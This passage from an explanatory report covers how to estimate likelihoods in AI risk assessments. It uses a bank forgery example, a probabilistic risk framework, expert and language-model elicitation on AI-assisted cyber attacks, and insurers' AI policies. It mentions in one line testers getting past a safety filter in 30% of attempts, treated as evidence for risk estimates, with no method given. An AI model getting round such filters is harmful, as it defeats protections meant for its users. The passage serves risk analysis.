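$$0.5 \times (0.01 \times 100{,}000) + 0.5 \times (0.09 \times 1{,}900{,}000) = 86{,}000$$

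dollars, because the attackers who succeed most often also take the most.

His deeper objection is that an intelligent attacker has no fixed probability of attacking a given target. Attackers look at the defences and choose accordingly, so any control the bank installs can change the rate it used to justify the control.

Suppose a gang tries to defraud the bank ten times a year, and each success costs the bank $1 million. Forged payslips succeed 3.3% of the time and forged tax statements 2.5% of the time, so the gang uses payslips. For $100,000 a year, the bank can add a check to either type of document, cutting the success rate for that type to 0.3%.

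| Checks installed | What the gang forges | Yearly attack loss | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Payslips | $330,000 | $0 | $330,000 |
| Payslips only | Tax statements | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Tax statements only | Payslips | $330,000 | $100,000 | $430,000 |
| Both | Either | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |

Installing both checks is the cheapest option, but an assessor who treats the probabilities as fixed would recommend the payslip check alone. They would expect attack losses to fall to $30,000, for a total of $130,000, and would see no reason to protect tax statements, which nobody has forged. But if the bank installs only the payslip check, the gang moves to tax statements, and the bank is worse off than with no checks.

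This result assumes that the whole gang switches, but some forgers may lack the skill or not know that tax statements are easier. If only 40% of the attempts move to tax statements and the rest stop, the payslip check alone costs the bank $100,000 + 0.4 × $250,000 = $200,000, no more than the price of both checks. The two options break even when around half of the attempts move, so the bank has to judge whether the real share is above or below that.

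Cox proposed modeling the defender's choice and the attacker's best response together instead, as the table does on a small scale. Such game-theoretic models replace a guess about the attack rate with guesses about what attackers want, know and can afford, which are sometimes easier to make. For example, a fraud team may have no idea how many attacks to expect next year but be fairly sure that a gang will try whichever document is easiest to forge.

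Assessors can also keep the probabilities and state the conditions they depend on. The bank can test and revise a claim such as "about 0.33 successful attacks a year, if a gang makes ten attempts and the checks stay as they are". Cox's objection is weaker against this claim than against 0.33 stated without conditions. A range with a break-even value also partly answers the objection, because nobody has to believe in one true rate. But a range based on past attacks can be wrong after a new control changes the attackers' behaviour, so the bank should recalculate the range for each control it considers.

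### How published AI risk assessments choose likelihoods

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chain of events leading to an accident and estimates the probability of each step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply it to general-purpose AI systems. The assessor describes a path from some property of the system to a harm, then estimates each step given that the previous ones have happened:

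$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Test results can be evidence for a step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor considers how closely the test resembled real use and records the 30% as partial support for an estimate.

Breaking a scenario into steps makes it easier to discuss, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps also multiplies their errors. If all three estimates are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, a typical combined error is closer to a factor of seven.

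The assessor then places the result in one of nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would seem more precise than they are. The levels apply to a stated period, such as one year or five, and the choice of period can matter as much as the evidence. At the bank's high attack rate, the chance of at least one successful attack on a branch is 5% in one year, which is below the highest level, and 22% in five years, which is within it.

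Under the framework, assessors whose estimates differ widely compare their reasoning, and the team then keeps the highest estimate that remains well justified. If three assessors defended the bank's three attack rates equally well, the team would use 0.05, which gives an expected loss of $50,000, compared with $19,800 for the average of the three. This rule makes it harder to overlook a serious danger, but it also favours the risks people disagree about most, so attacks would move up the bank's ranking partly because nobody has good data on them.

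The severity scale starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so a single $1 million attack on the bank would fall below it. A forgery that succeeded at all 40 branches would cost $40 million and reach the lowest level. The framework is meant for assessing harm to society, so a bank using it would need its own severity scale. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record how sensitive each result is to changes in critical assumptions, which is worth doing at any scale. They also say that correlated failures across several AI systems are a problem that needs better methods.

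#### Asking experts

Where nobody has counted the events, an assessor can ask experts for estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method in full. The targets are ordinary computer systems, so the results can't supply the bank's missing attack rate, but they show how much a risk estimate can depend on who makes it.

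Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

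The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons and gave new estimates. This model alone required 50 estimates from each person. To cover the other risk models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

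In the ransomware model, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's. For example, if three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3³ = 0.027 of the original, or about 37 times smaller. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

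The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would expect, but for others the two were almost unrelated. One expert gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however difficult.

Murray and colleagues also varied their assumption about what AI can do. With the AI systems available in October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a future system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk.

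The researchers suspect that part of this reduction came from the shape of the estimates. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the starting data. That matters because of how they calculated the average for a quantity. With a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a highest value $b$, the average is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

The formula gives an average of 0.014 a year for the bank's attack rates of 0.001, 0.0083 and 0.05, and an expected loss of $14,000. If an assessor keeps the best guess of 0.0083 but narrows the range to 0.004–0.0126, the average falls to 0.0083 and the expected loss falls by about 40%, to $8,300. A reviewer should therefore ask for the whole range, and be suspicious when two estimates in the same comparison have ranges of very different widths.

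The researchers then tested whether one factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in total risk. None did, so better data on a single factor, such as the number of attackers, would not settle the result. The bank is in a better position because its ranking depends mainly on one unknown rate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that attackers, defenders and the police keep adapting to one another, so such models need constant revision. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. A model that assumes losses from encryption would be out of date for that group.

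#### Declining to choose

Assessors can also leave likelihood out. DSIT's assessment lists vulnerabilities at each stage of an AI system's life, including misconfigured cloud services, concept drift and model theft, but doesn't rank them. The assessors thought a ranking would be subjective and found no literature to base one on.

Declining to estimate likelihoods is understandable when data is lacking, but a bank with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Given an unranked list, it will probably treat every item as equally urgent or choose by instinct, and either way it is assuming likelihoods without writing them down. Giving a wide range of likelihoods with a break-even value would be just as honest about the lack of data and more useful.

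### How insurers treat AI failures

Insurers must estimate how likely a loss is in order to price it, or else refuse to cover it, and in 2025 they priced some AI risks and refused others. In May, the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were backing a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Armilla tests a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below the tested level. The newspaper gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. This type of policy suits drift because the insurer can measure the model's initial performance and the contract defines what counts as failure.

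Other insurers were more wary. In November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer may exclude these liabilities only because it can't estimate how often failures will happen or how many customers will suffer at once, so an exclusion doesn't mean that it expects frequent failures.

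The bank's figures help explain the fear of simultaneous losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 unrelated sites against an attack that costs $1 million and occurs at a rate of 0.0083 a year at each site. It can expect about eight claims a year and will rarely have more than 15. If all the sites use one provider's model and a single attack works on every one, the expected cost is still $8.3 million a year, but the insurer now has a 0.8% chance each year of losing $1 billion. It might reasonably charge far more for the second group, or refuse to cover it.

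An insurance premium can be a misleading guide to the failure rate because part of it may compensate the insurer for the risk of simultaneous claims. Suppose an insurer charges $12,000 a year for $1 million of cover and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims. The implied attack rate is 0.6 × 12,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0072 a year. If the premium includes compensation for simultaneous claims, the insurer's estimate of the attack rate is lower. An assessor who uses a quote as evidence should ask how the insurer calculated it.

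### Checks for a reviewer

Someone who reviews a risk assessment rarely has time to repeat it. Six questions will find most of the problems described above.

| Check | Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Does each rate apply to one site, the whole organisation or one request, and over what period? | One branch for one year |
| Source of each rate | Did someone count it, borrow it or guess it? | Misconfiguration and drift counted over 60 system-years; attack assumed |
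| Range | Which other values fit the evidence? | Misconfiguration 0.07 to 0.28; drift 0.04 to 0.22; attack up to 0.05, or 0.25 if staff notice one in five |
| Break-even value | At what rate would the ranking or the decision change? | 0.005 attacks a year for the ranking; 0.004 for buying the forgery check |
| Dependence | What could affect many sites at once, or make another failure more likely? | The central settings file; a forgery that works everywhere; a wrong threshold |
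| Revision | Which events would make the figures out of date? | A new model, document type or group of customers; a new forgery method; any successful attack |

The unit of a rate is the quickest thing to check, and a mistake in it can cause the largest errors. If a rate already covers the whole bank and an assessor multiplies it by 40, every estimated loss will be 40 times too high. To check the source of a rate, the reviewer should look for the count and the exposure used to calculate it. If the rate comes from another organisation, the assessment should explain why that organisation's systems and attackers resemble the bank's.

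A better estimate can change the decision only if the plausible range includes the break-even value. The bank's attack range does, so the assessor should either gather more evidence or choose controls that make sense at any rate in the range. The trial release at one branch is a good candidate because its value doesn't depend on the attack rate.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what will trigger a new assessment, including major model updates, newly discovered exploits and scheduled reviews, and naming a person responsible for starting it. Khlaaf recommends a written "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. If the bank's description covers domestic payslips and a branch begins to accept foreign ones, the old failure rates no longer apply at that branch.

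The bank can work out beforehand how much new evidence would change its estimate. Under the convention of adding half a failure to the count, another year without an attack would lower the estimated attack rate from 0.0083 to 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005, the break-even value. A single successful attack in that year would raise it to 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.015, making the expected cost of attacks three times that of drift.
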